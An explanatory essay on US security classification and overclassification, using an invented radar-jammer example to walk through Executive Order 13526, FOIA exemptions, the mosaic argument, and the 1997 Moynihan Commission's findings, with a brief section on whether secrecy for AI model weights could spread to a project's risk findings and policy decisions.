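# Overclassification and the spread of government secrecy beyond its original reasons

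## How the United States makes information secret

The United States government keeps military, diplomatic and intelligence information secret mainly by classifying it. An official marks the information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, and then only people with a security clearance who need it for their work may see it. Overclassification means classifying information that does not need to be secret, or classifying it at a higher level or for longer than necessary. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, in its *Overview* (1997), called effective secrecy indispensable to government, but concluded that the American system "neither protects nor releases national security information particularly well".

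### Where the rules come from

Presidents, far more than Congress, have written the rules for classifying information. The armed forces issued the first regulations in 1912. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea, 1998) traces the presidential system to March 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued an order based on a 1938 law about the security of military installations. Nothing in that law's history suggests that Congress expected it to lead to a classification system. A 1951 order extended the power to classify to non-military agencies, and later presidents tightened or loosened the rules by replacing earlier orders. Ronald Reagan's 1982 order required officials to classify information when in doubt, but the current order requires them to leave it unclassified.

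The current executive order on classification is the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which Barack Obama signed on 29 December 2009. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, writes binding directives under it and checks that agencies comply. The order remained in force in late 2026. ISOO (2026) cited it as authority in a 17 August notice on appeals and mentioned no replacement in the notices it had posted by early November.

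### What an official may classify

Under the White House order, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or have produced it or paid someone else to produce it. The information must concern one of a list of eligible subjects. Finally, the official must conclude that its unauthorised release "reasonably could be expected to result in damage to the national security", and must be able to identify or describe the damage. National security here means national defence and foreign relations.

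The classification level depends on the damage that disclosure is expected to cause. Information is Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage". The order does not define "serious" or "exceptionally grave", so two careful officials can classify the same fact at different levels.

The list of subjects that can be classified covers military plans and weapons, intelligence sources and methods, codes, foreign relations, information other governments have shared in confidence, the safeguarding of nuclear materials, weapons of mass destruction, and the weaknesses or capabilities of systems and infrastructure related to national security. It also includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", which could describe much of advanced industry. Basic research with no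 clear link to national security cannot be classified, but the list otherwise excludes little, so the damage test has to provide most of the restraint. Officials may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new that meets the test.

No one may classify information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare a person or an agency embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. The ban depends on the official's purpose, so a file that records a crime can lawfully stay secret if its release would damage national security. An outsider who cannot read the file will have trouble telling why the official classified it.

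An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and if the doubt is about the level, the official must choose the lower one. Courts cannot enforce this rule, because the order expressly creates no right to judicial review of it. The order's sanctions cover improper classification as well as leaks, so an official who classifies improperly can, at least in principle, be reprimanded, suspended or stripped of classifying authority.

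### One report, from 2026 to 2051

Suppose that engineers at an Air Force laboratory finish a report in March 2026 on a new radar jammer, a device that drowns enemy radar in noise. Their trials show that heavy rain halves its range. The jammer is invented, but the rules described here come from the White House order. The engineers have no authority to classify the report, so they guard it as if it were classified and send it to an official who does have that authority, who must answer within 30 days.

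On 1 April she marks the finding Secret, because an enemy who knew about the rain could wait for bad weather and then attack, which she judges to be serious damage. This is original classification, a first decision that a piece of information must be secret. She has to identify herself on the report, cite the applicable entry on the subject list, and set an end date. If she cannot name an earlier date, the default is ten years, though she may go up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough to require it. She picks 1 April 2051. She must also mark which portions are Secret and which are not, so the pages on cost and schedule stay unclassified.

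Her office then writes the decision into a classification guide, a list that tells the programme's staff which facts to mark, at what level and for how long. An extract might look like this:

| Fact about the jammer | Marking | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The Air Force is developing it | Unclassified | none |
| Total cost of the programme | Unclassified | none |
| Loss of range in rain | Secret | 25 years |
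| Radar frequencies it can jam | Secret | 25 years |

In 2028 an analyst writes a briefing on whether to buy two hundred jammers. One paragraph mentions the rain, which the guide lists as Secret, so he gives the paragraph the same marking. This is derivative classification, which means marking a new document secret because it repeats or draws on information already classified. It requires regular training but no special authority. He should put the secret paragraph in a separate annex whenever practicable. If he leaves it in the body, the whole briefing, including the purchasing advice, must be handled as Secret, even though most of its paragraphs are marked Unclassified.

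Copying classified information into a new document can also keep it secret for longer. A colleague who combines the briefing with another report that is secret until 2053 must give the new document the later date. Someone who writes a paper directly from the guide in 2031 may mark it as secret for up to 25 years from its own date, until 2056.

Nearly all classification is derivative. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) reports 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. This ratio is rough because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent, which is also why ISOO has published no government-wide totals since.

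The jammer report can be declassified before 2051. Anyone with authorised access may challenge the marking. Outsiders can request a mandatory declassification review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025), any US citizen, permanent resident or American organisation may do so. The request has to describe the document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard for someone who does not know what exists. The Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, can also recommend that the President release records of particular public interest.

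If the agency refuses a review request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), a group of senior officials from six departments and offices that rules on whether disputed information should stay classified. Requesters may also go to the panel if the agency has not answered within a year. Under the procedures ISOO set out in August 2026, the panel may then send the case back and give the agency another year. When the panel declassifies something, agencies must change their guides to match.

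If nobody intervenes, the marking on the report lapses on 1 April 2051. A leak before then would not change this, because unauthorised publication does not declassify information. A general rule also applies to records of permanent historical value, which lose their classification on 31 December of the twenty-fifth year after their origin, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. If the report contains CIA material, the National Archives refers those pages to the CIA, which ordinarily loses its claim to keep them classified if it does not decide within a year.

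The Air Force could still seek an exemption. One of the nine grounds protects "state-of-the-art technology within a U.S. weapon system", which might fit a jammer that is still flying in 2051. The agency must notify ISCAP at least a year ahead, explain why the information needs longer protection, and propose a new end date. If the panel refuses, the agency head may appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime. Exempted records generally lose their classification at 50 years, but information about human intelligence sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay secret longer, as can other information in extraordinary cases.

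### Nuclear secrets and special access programmes

Some secrets get more protection than a Secret or Top Secret marking provides. A special access programme limits a particular class of information to a small number of named or specially approved people. Ordinarily, only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules for access are not enough. The White House order calls for keeping the number of these programmes to "an absolute minimum" and reviewing each one every year. It also lets agency heads limit outside oversight of extraordinarily sensitive programmes by restricting the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone.

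The secrecy of nuclear weapons information has a separate legal basis. *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information when it moved control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission in 1946. Congress named the protected information Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, defines it as all information concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

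Relyea describes Restricted Data as "born secret". For the jammer, an official had to look at a particular finding and describe the damage its release would do. A new idea for a bomb, by contrast, is secret from the moment it exists, without any official deciding so, and it stays secret until the government decides to release it. The definition covers information even if the government doesn't own it. The 25-year timetable doesn't apply either, because the executive order leaves the declassification of Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act.

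### Controlled unclassified information and the Freedom of Information Act

Agencies also restrict much information that they do not classify. In the 1990s, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy counted more than 50 markings for such information. The White House's *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010), another Obama order, set out to replace these improvised labels with one programme. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information whose handling and release the government restricts under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, for instance to protect privacy or security. The programme was still running in September 2026, when ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that they must identify a date or event for lifting the controls and have a process for challenging them.

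An agency cannot refuse a public request for a record just because the record is marked as controlled, as an Arizona Daily Star column pointed out in arguing against a Department of Defense proposal to change this. In the proposal, the department asked Congress in 2026 for power to withhold some controlled information related to national security. It argued that adversaries could learn of vulnerabilities from unclassified records, and that a uniform rule would make withholding decisions more consistent. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the proposal would require the Secretary of Defense to determine in writing that the harm from disclosure outweighed the public interest. Critics see the proposal as a way to keep records from the public without meeting the tests for classification.

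The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people request records from agencies and sue if an agency refuses. The Act has nine exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, so a requester suing for the jammer report would have to argue that the rain finding does not meet, or no longer meets, the executive order's standards. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and agencies use it to withhold Restricted Data.

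Two exemptions unrelated to classification matter a good deal when the government deals with a technology company. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that outsiders, usually companies, have given to an agency. Exemption 5 protects communications within and between agencies that would be privileged in a lawsuit, including legal advice and discussions before a decision. Declassifying a document removes only Exemption 1 as a reason to withhold it, so an agency can declassify a memo on whether to approve a product and still withhold the company's data under Exemption 4 and its own staff's recommendations under Exemption 5.

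### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a finished AI model. A language model's weights start out more or less random. The developer's computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of the next word or part of a word with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across an enormous body of text, which takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months for the largest models. The result is a file of billions of numbers or more. To use the model, a computer loads the file and performs a fixed series of calculations with those numbers on each new piece of text.

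This makes the file unusually valuable to a thief, because someone who copies the weights has the finished product. A spy who learned about the jammer and the rain would know only one weakness of one device, and a spy who copied the jammer's blueprints would still have to build it. With suitable computers and software, someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying for the research or training, and can train it further to remove the developer's safeguards. The developer still has the original file and may not notice the theft. However, the thief does not learn from the stolen model how to make the next one, and needs a lot of chips to run it for many users.

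DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that a presidential directive tells US agencies to protect the most capable AI models, called frontier models, and the data centres that power them from foreign adversaries. Executive Order 13526 does not cover model weights that a private company owns and controls, because classification applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Weights from a government project could qualify quite easily, because they would fit the order's category for scientific and technological matters and an official would have little trouble describing the damage from losing them.

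But an AI project also produces risk findings, incident records, thresholds for going ahead, opinions on its legal authority and decisions about how its AI is used. A few of these, such as an incident report that describes a gap in the data centre's defences, would help a thief. Many would not, but the people who write them may work in the same offices, on the same secure networks and from the same classification guide as the people who guard the weights. Would secrecy adopted to prevent theft of the weights extend to the project's risk findings and policy decisions?

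## What counts as overclassification

Critics of government secrecy use "overclassification" for at least six different faults, and a document can have one of them without the others. Steven Aftergood noted in Secrecy News (2013), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, that the term has no widely accepted definition and that any remedy will depend on how people understand the problem.

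### Six different faults

Officials sometimes classify information that does not meet the executive order's conditions. Aftergood mentions embassy dinner menus, which have no bearing on national security, and newspaper articles, which the government does not own. In June 2011 the National Security Agency announced that it had declassified an 1809 study of cryptography. The Los Angeles Times pointed out in *When secrecy gets out of hand* (2011) that the study had been on Google Books for years and had never met the standards for classification.

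Other information deserves some protection but is classified at too high a level. The CIA's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (1976), an internal study based largely on staff interviews, cites a city map of Moscow and a request for a computer terminal, both stamped Top Secret. Aftergood thinks mistakes about level often matter little, but the CIA study describes more serious effects. Staff who saw Secret on everything stopped trusting it to protect what was really sensitive, and they added further restrictions until the agency's central computer system recognised some 1,400 combinations of control markings.

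A marking can also be right at first and last too long. If the Air Force scrapped its last jammer in 2035, the finding about rain would needlessly stay Secret until 2051, even though the official who classified it in 2026 had made no mistake. *Systematic Overclassification of Defense Information Poses Challenge for President Obama's Secrecy Review*, from History News Network, describes decades-old documents, some on the 1973 October War, that Pentagon reviewers censored after earlier reviewers had released them in full. At the CIA in the 1970s, secretaries routinely exempted almost every classified page from automatic declassification by typing that a date was impossible to determine. The 1976 study called this practice "highly suspect", but its own cover carries the same exemption, and the CIA released it in December 2012.

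Sometimes one sensitive paragraph keeps a whole document secret, as it could with the briefing on buying jammers. The CIA study described cases where the sensitive item made up perhaps one per cent of the document. One group of analysts regularly added codeword material, meaning intelligence with extra limits on access, to a report so that a fast in-house press would print the report the same day. The codeword passages may have been marked correctly, but the rest of the report was wrongly restricted along with them.

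Classifying information to hide a mistake is wrong because of the motive. If the official had marked the rain finding Secret only to spare the jammer's designers embarrassment, she would have broken the executive order, even though a conscientious colleague would have chosen the same marking. The CIA study found a great deal of careless classification but no apparent attempts to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. This is weak evidence, since few employees would volunteer such a motive to a colleague writing a study.

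Finally, information may meet every condition in the order even though releasing it would do more good than harm. Aftergood considers this the most important kind of overclassification. His examples are the CIA's use of waterboarding, the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, and the Justice Department's legal opinions on each. All of this fell within the subjects the order covers, and officials could have classified it at the right level with a sensible end date. But secrecy kept the public from consenting to, or rejecting, a major change in what its government did. Aftergood adds that the order lists what officials "may" classify and never requires them to classify anything, so they can choose not to classify a document that qualifies.

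### What the 2010 Act left out

Congress tried to address the problem with the *Reducing Over-Classification Act* (2010). The Act's findings cite the 9/11 Commission, which had concluded that security rules encouraged overclassification and kept agencies from sharing what they knew. According to SpaceNews, the sponsor, Representative Jane Harman, said the law would stop officials from classifying intelligence to protect turf or avoid embarrassment.

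The Act defines original and derivative classification, "executive agency" and Executive Order 13526, but not overclassification. The rest is mostly about procedure. It requires regular training, lets agencies consider accurate classification when they award bonuses, and calls for more marking of individual portions of intelligence reports. It also tells the Department of Homeland Security to prepare unclassified versions of intelligence for state and local governments when these would be useful. Each classifying agency's inspector general had to evaluate twice by September 2016 whether staff followed the rules and which practices might contribute to "persistent misclassification".

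The inspectors asked ISOO for a definition, and it replied that information is overclassified when it does not meet one or more of the order's standards for classification. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, in its *Audit of the Department of Justice's Implementation of and Compliance with Certain Classification Requirements* (2013), took this to include classifying information at too high a level. The telephone records programme could not have counted as overclassified under that definition. The audit reported no widespread misclassification in its small sample, and Aftergood argued that a broader definition would have produced a different result.

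Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified records, made a similar argument in October 2013, soon after the 1976 CIA study became public. It said the Act failed to define its key term and missed the larger problem that too many documents technically meet the standards for classification but should not be classified. It cited the CIA study as proof that this flaw was old.

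The criticism of the Act is largely right. The Act's findings mention needless limits on public access, and its rules on marking portions address documents withheld in full because of one paragraph, but it has no provision for officials or inspectors to consider how secrecy harms the public. The CIA study gives weak support to the rest of the argument. Most of its examples, such as time cards marked Secret for employees who worked openly for the agency, clearly fail the legal test for classification, and its author blamed staff for not reading the definitions strictly.

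Still, the study also criticized the criteria as vague, which makes it hard to say which documents fail them. The order in force in 1976 did not explain "damage", the test for Confidential. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the same complaint about the current order and reports that the State Department often clears a document for release and the CIA then overrules it.

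### Weighing harm against benefit

To judge whether information that meets the legal test should nevertheless be public, an official needs a second test, which compares the harm of release with its benefits. Withhold the information only if

p × H > B

where p is the probability that release would cause harm that would not have happened anyway, H is the size of that harm, and B is the value of disclosure to the public, to other agencies and to science.

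The 2010 study *What Should Be Classified?*, summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, names four conditions that must all be met for secrecy to prevent harm. Martin Libicki and colleagues wrote it at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. Classification must make an adversary less likely to get the information, the information must change what the adversary knows, the new knowledge must affect a decision, and the decision must damage the United States. If any of these conditions fails, there is no case for secrecy, even if secrecy has no drawbacks. The researchers applied this reasoning to a set of Pentagon protocols for sharing data and found no good reason to classify the set as a whole.

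Suppose the Air Force is deciding whether to publish the rain finding. All the numbers are invented, and each probability is conditional on the steps above it having occurred.

| Step | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Secrecy would have kept the finding from the enemy | 0.6 |
| The finding tells the enemy something new | 0.5 |
| The enemy changes its plans as a result | 0.2 |
| The new plans damage the United States | 0.5 |

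Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.03. If the damage would cost $2 billion, the expected harm is 0.03 × $2 billion, or $60 million. Suppose publication is worth $50 million to the public, because voters and Congress could question the purchase of two hundred jammers. It is worth another $20 million to the Coast Guard, whose engineers lack the clearances to read the report and are about to buy a similar device, and $10 million to scientists who study how rain absorbs radio waves. The benefits total $80 million, so the Air Force should publish. An official could probably still classify the finding lawfully, because the order sets no minimum probability of damage and does not require her to estimate the benefits of release.

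If the enemy were twice as likely to change its plans, the expected harm would be $120 million and the Air Force should keep the finding secret. The answer therefore depends on a number that nobody can measure well. The Public Interest Declassification Board wrote in *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) that estimating damage is often "an exercise in speculation and more art than science". It also noted that agencies often decide in isolation, which makes it hard for an official to know what a document would be worth to anyone else.

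Some officials have long weighed the benefits of disclosure against its risks. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter in a manual on classification, describes this as an unwritten step that classifiers generally take, although Reagan's 1982 order did not require it. The next chapter, *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, traces the practice back to 1945, when a committee of Manhattan Project scientists weighed military risk against the national welfare in deciding which atomic research to release. In 1970 the Secretary of Defense told his department to consider the advantages of openness in every classification decision.

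Jimmy Carter's order told officials to weigh the public interest in some declassification decisions. According to the same chapter, judges hearing Freedom of Information Act cases then became more willing to second-guess the government's claims about damage, so Reagan's order dropped the requirement. The current order has restored it in a weak form. It presumes that information that still meets the classification standards needs continued protection, but allows that "in some exceptional cases" the public interest in disclosure may outweigh the damage. A senior official decides, and no court can enforce the provision. The order does not require officials to weigh the public interest when they first classify something.

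The strict comparison of p × H with B also lets a small difference decide the outcome, which may be unwise when a mistake could be catastrophic. The chapter on balancing proposes different standards of proof for different subjects. Information in an area crucial to national security would stay secret, whatever the benefits of release, unless the classifier was certain beyond a reasonable doubt that it would not help an adversary. In less important areas, information of major significance to public debate would be secret only if the risks of release clearly outweighed the benefits. This seems sensible, but it gives officials a reason to call their own area crucial.

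### Scope expansion

Scope expansion means that secrecy has spread from the information it was meant to protect to other information that the same reason does not cover. It concerns the boundary around a whole body of information, while all six faults concern a particular document or piece of information.

The Air Force classified the finding about how rain affects the jammer so that an enemy could not wait for bad weather. Suppose one official later classifies the names of the jammer's foreign suppliers, because publication could strain relations with their governments. Another classifies the delivery schedule, because it shows which bases will go without jammers until 2030. Each official can cite a subject on the order's list and describe some damage that disclosure could cause. An inspector who checked the markings one at a time might find nothing wrong, even though secrecy has spread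 from the finding about rain to much of the programme's business.

Either addition might be justified, so scope expansion is not always a mistake. But each needs its own reason, and the danger to pilots in bad weather doesn't justify either. Overclassification also doesn't always expand the scope of what is secret. An official who marks the rain finding Top Secret has overclassified it without making anything else secret.

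In 1976 the CIA study described something close to this, which it called the "layered secret", a legitimate secret surrounded by successive layers of secrecy. Some layers are necessary. The combination to a safe is harmless in itself, but anyone who has it can open the safe. The study advised continually checking that the secret at the centre was still secret and that each layer was still needed. It cited a Pentagon early-warning satellite whose workings remained classified after the press and a congressional committee had described them publicly.

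A second CIA (1977) study estimated that up to half of the agency's total working hours might involve codeword material, which carries one kind of added protection, but cautioned that no exact accounting was possible. The estimate does not measure how much of that material needed the protection.

A government that classified an AI model's weights to stop theft would need a separate reason to classify the project's legal opinion on whether the model may be used for surveillance.

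### When harmless facts combine

Officials often defend a wider boundary with the mosaic argument, which holds that facts harmless on their own can become harmful in combination. *Ryan Noah Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, published by FindLaw, recounts a test called Operation Mosaic, which FBI director William Webster described in 1982. The test showed that people could learn about sensitive sources by combining innocuous records released under the Freedom of Information Act with other releases or with what they already knew.

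In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) observed that nobody disputes that harmless records can be revealing when combined, but that people usually raise the point to argue for something. Just Security reported that the government had increasingly used this theory since 2001 to resist requests for records. David Pozen, who traced its history in the Yale Law Journal in 2005, argued that it is especially prone to abuse, according to WNYC Studios. An official can say that a harmless record might complete a picture for an adversary, and a requester who cannot see the other pieces cannot show otherwise.

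Suppose the Air Force holds two unclassified lists from the jammer trials. One gives the weather on each day, and the other gives the distance between the jammer and the test radar on each day. Neither list shows a problem on its own, but together they show that the crew halved the distance whenever it rained. The combined table reveals the rain finding, so the Air Force may classify it under the executive order's rule on compilations. The Air Force must also withhold at least one list, or anyone could rebuild the table.

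The argument is sound here because the official can name the secret that the pieces would reveal, and that secret meets the damage test by itself. She can also show that withholding the list of distances makes a difference, since the enemy cannot work out the answer from public sources. Withholding the list protects the same fact for the same reason, so it does not expand the scope of secrecy. She does not need to withhold the weather, which anyone could look up.

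If her only reason for classifying the distances is that they might one day combine with something unknown, the same reason would apply to the jammer's price, the laboratory's canteen menu or any other fact about the programme. The CIA study accepted the mosaic argument where the combination itself met the criteria for classification, but said it was often "specious", particularly for lists and compilations of unclassified items.

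## What official reviews found, from the Moynihan Commission to 2026

The 1976 CIA study covered a single agency, but most panels that have examined secrecy across the government since the 1950s have similarly concluded that officials keep too much secret and guard it poorly. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy conducted the fullest of these inquiries and reported in 1997. It is usually called the Moynihan Commission, after its chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a Democratic senator from New York.

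### Twelve commissioners and two tasks

The Commission grew out of frustration in Congress. In *Chairman's Foreword*, Moynihan recalled that Senator John Kerry had served on a committee that reviewed thousands of classified documents about missing American soldiers. Kerry thought that at most a couple of hundred pages still needed protection, and that officials had often used classification to hide political embarrassment.

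According to Relyea, a law of April 1994 required the Commission to examine how the government grants security clearances and to recommend ways to reduce the volume of classified information, so that legitimate secrets would be better protected. President Clinton chose four of the twelve members, and the Republican and Democratic leaders in each house of Congress chose two apiece. Several members had worked with classified information for years. John Deutch was Director of Central Intelligence, and Martin Faga had run the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates spy satellites. Jesse Helms, a conservative Republican senator, served alongside John Podesta of the Clinton White House.

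The commission's members met 13 times between January 1995 and December 1996. They heard witnesses and held sessions with defence contractors and users of the National Archives, while their staff visited agencies, sent out questionnaires and read samples of classified documents. They did not study covert action or the intelligence budget. They also left out most of the secrecy rules for private companies, such as those on patents, trade secrets and exports, so their findings barely cover how the government handles a company's confidential technology.

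All twelve members of the Moynihan Commission endorsed the *Report of the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy* (1997) and its 16 recommendations. In the report's opening letter, Moynihan and his vice chairman noted that Congress had authorised only one earlier inquiry into government secrecy by statute, 40 years before.

### Secrecy as regulation

Moynihan wanted the public to think of secrecy as a form of government regulation. Ordinary regulations tell people how to behave, so the government has to publish them. Classification determines what people may know. Moynihan called secrecy the "ultimate mode" of regulation because citizens do not even know that the government is regulating them.

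Moynihan thought Congress should bring secrecy under control much as it had done with federal regulations. In *Testimony of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan* (1997), he told colleagues how federal agencies in the early 1930s had issued rules with the force of law that the public could not easily find. Erwin Griswold, a law professor, complained about this in a 1934 article. The next year, Congress created the Federal Register, where agencies must publish their rules, and in 1946 it passed a law that set procedures for making and challenging them.

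Congress had so far left the subject almost entirely to presidents, who had issued six executive orders on it since 1951. The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy observed that a new order had appeared every time the White House changed parties, except under Kennedy. Representatives of the agencies that classify information wrote most of each order in private. An official who took part in one of these drafting efforts said the agencies contained "no institutional advocates for reform".

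Officials who disliked an order could wait for the next one. Agencies had not fully carried out Jimmy Carter's declassification rules when Ronald Reagan scaled them back. In September 1996 the Commission's staff read about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency. Nearly every intelligence report among them carried a marking that set no date for declassification, although Clinton had abolished that marking well over a year earlier. The agency had put off updating its computers because it expected the rules to change again.

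Moynihan's comparison of secrecy with regulation makes a good case for more outside supervision. It is less exact than he suggested, because the executive orders are public and a person who requests a record can sue for it, though the public cannot see how officials apply the orders millions of times a year. The comparison also does not show that there is too much secrecy, since a government could in principle make very few secret decisions and make them all well.

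### A system that did neither job well

The Moynihan Commission's best-known finding is that the classification system neither protected nor released information particularly well. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described leaks as almost routine. Loyal officials gave classified information to reporters to win policy disputes or to support a policy already settled, which rewarded the least scrupulous among them. Many leaks came from senior people. The Commission also suspected that weak punishment for leaks led agencies to tighten classification instead.

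Moynihan's main example of failed protection was VENONA, an Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage in the United States. The Army began passing the results to the FBI in 1948. A cipher clerk named William Weisband told the Soviet Union about the project that year, but the CIA did not hear of it until 1952. Harry Truman, who publicly dismissed the charges of espionage, may never have heard of the project, even after the Soviet Union knew about it.

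The government's historians of VENONA, whom Moynihan quotes, were more cautious. They found no definitive evidence either way about Truman. They also thought that continued secrecy "was not illogical" while the United States was fighting in Korea and might soon have to fight the Soviet Union, since any advantage in codebreaking seemed too valuable to give up. But they acknowledged that the secrecy left both sides without the best evidence when Americans argued bitterly about Soviet spies in the 1950s.

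The Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification* concluded that officials still classified more than national security required, often "by rote". One intelligence agency marked a memo about a family open day Confidential because the person who signed it was under cover, although the author could have left out the name. Another agency classified the whole agenda of a meeting with the Commission because of one inessential word. When staff asked why certain briefing slides were secret, they got answers like "This is just the way we prepare our materials."

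Another of the Commission's examples is closer to scope expansion. Officials trying to protect certain weapons systems had also classified much of the information about the logistics and administration supporting those systems. The Commission doubted that releasing this information could have done any damage. It did not name the weapons or say how often this had happened.

The Commission roughly estimated that agencies also held over 1.5 billion classified pages that were at least 25 years old. The Moynihan Commission's *Common Sense Declassification and Public Access* attributed much of the delay in declassifying them to shared ownership. If a State Department document quoted the CIA and the Pentagon, each had to review its own part, and none faced a deadline for replying. The Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that 90 per cent of its reports needed another agency's review before release.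 Some officials also didn't regard public access as part of their job. One employee said that colleagues often thought of people who requested records as "the enemy".

### The case for fewer secrets

Congress had asked the Commission both to protect secrecy and to reduce it, and the members argued that reducing it would help protect the secrets that remained. Every classified document costs money to store, move and eventually review, and everyone who needs to read it must have a clearance. If officials classify less, they can spend more on guarding what remains, and fewer people need access to it. The Commission also quoted Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that when everything is classified, nothing is. Employees are more likely to respect a Secret stamp if they see it only on things that matter.

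The files offered some support for this. A Pentagon committee had warned in 1956 that there was so much classified paper that people were becoming careless with all of it, and the 1976 CIA study found the same among the agency's staff. In 1996, the National Reconnaissance Office had stopped hiding the fact of its satellite launches, explaining that it wanted to spend its resources "protecting the things that are worth protecting".

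But the Commission offered no figures to show that agencies that classified less had lost fewer secrets. It also found that the main danger came from insiders who decided to spy after they had been cleared. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who betrayed American agents to Moscow, had access to secrets that any reformed system would have kept, so declassifying trivial memos would not have stopped him. The argument that classifying less protects the remaining secrets better is stronger for leaks and carelessness than for espionage, and it assumes that agencies would use the money and attention they saved to guard those secrets.

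### Where secrecy is indispensable

The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy also explained why governments need secrets. In military operations, secrecy protects surprise. The commission cited the Second World War, when the Allies concealed their work on German and Japanese codes. If either enemy had learned that the Allies could read its messages, it could have changed its codes and ended the advantage.

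The example for technology was Lockheed's Skunk Works, a workshop that from the 1950s rapidly developed aircraft for spying on the Soviet Union. A country that knew how such an aircraft worked could have started work on a defence before it flew. Lockheed became a model for later secret aircraft programmes, and the head of the workshop told the Commission that the company had tried to protect its technical capabilities without imposing needless costs or restrictions on its own people. This account is evidence, although from an interested party, that a project can guard a valuable technology tightly without making everything around it secret.

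Diplomats need secrecy because a negotiator who reveals a fallback position has in effect conceded it. Richard Nixon's opening to China in 1972 followed secret talks that either government might have found hard to continue in public. People who inform on their own governments or on terrorist groups need secrecy most, since exposure can get them killed and scare others away from coming forward.

The commissioners also defended secrecy for discussions inside the government, because officials who had to do all their thinking in public might offer only safe opinions, settle on a policy too early and never consider unusual options. For this reason, drafts and memos often stay classified after the final policy is public. This argument supports extending secrecy about a technology to officials' deliberations about it, but not to the decisions they reach, and it weakens with time. The Commission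 itself warned that long secrecy conceals who dissented, and that when a policy fails, the dissenters may turn out to have been right.

The commissioners acknowledged that successful secrecy is hard to study. They used old examples partly because most of the recent wartime successes were still classified. The public record therefore contains many cases in which secrecy was foolish and few in which it worked, which tends to make the system look worse than it is.

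### The vice chairman's reservations

The vice chairman, Larry Combest, was a Republican congressman from Texas who had chaired the House intelligence committee. In his *Vice Chairman's Foreword*, he agreed that the government classified too much and kept it secret for too long, but worried that the report leaned too far towards openness. If the system had to lean one way, he wrote, "it should err on the side of secrecy". The present executive order's rule on doubtful cases favours openness instead.

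His reason was that the government can still release a document it has kept secret too long, but it can't take back an informant's name once it has been disclosed. He also denied that secrecy was a habit left over from the Cold War, arguing that foreign governments would keep spying on the United States whatever happened to the Soviet Union.

Combest objected in particular to bulk declassification, in which archivists release whole groups of old files after checking samples instead of every line. He argued that a foreign intelligence service could search millions of released pages for patterns that no American reviewer had noticed, such as how the CIA recruits people or what interests it most. This is one of the better forms of the mosaic argument because Combest could name the secret at risk.

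The Commission had some evidence against Combest's concern. In 1994 Clinton ordered the release of old records at the National Archives, most of them from before the Vietnam War. Archivists and agencies set aside the most sensitive groups of files and released about 40 million pages, for less than $400 per million pages. The Moynihan Commission reported no sign that anything still sensitive had been released. This suggests that there were no obvious blunders, but it does not fully answer Combest, since a foreign intelligence service that found a useful pattern in the records would be unlikely to disclose it.

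Combest also doubted that clearing the whole backlog would benefit taxpayers, and he preferred to start with documents that mattered to history or public policy. He supported many of the proposals for a new law but warned that Congress might weaken it until it did little except make people think the problem was solved.

### The proposed law

The Commission's main recommendation was that Congress write the basic principles of classification into a statute. The President would still decide which subjects officials could classify, and would publish the procedures for public comment. Officials would have to show a need for secrecy and weigh it against the public benefit of disclosure. The law would also state that it gave no one authority to withhold information from Congress.

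Information would stay classified for no more than ten years unless the agency reviewed it and certified, based on current risks, that it still needed protection. After 30 years, everything would become public unless release would demonstrably harm a person or an ongoing government activity.

The first limit would make a large difference to the jammer report, which is marked Secret from 2026 until 2051. If the Air Force scrapped its last jammer in 2035, the official who had to recertify the rain finding in 2036 could hardly claim that it still protected pilots, and the finding would come out 15 years sooner than under the present rules. The benefit depends on how seriously the official takes the task. Someone who certifies hundreds of documents in an afternoon will probably keep most of them secret.

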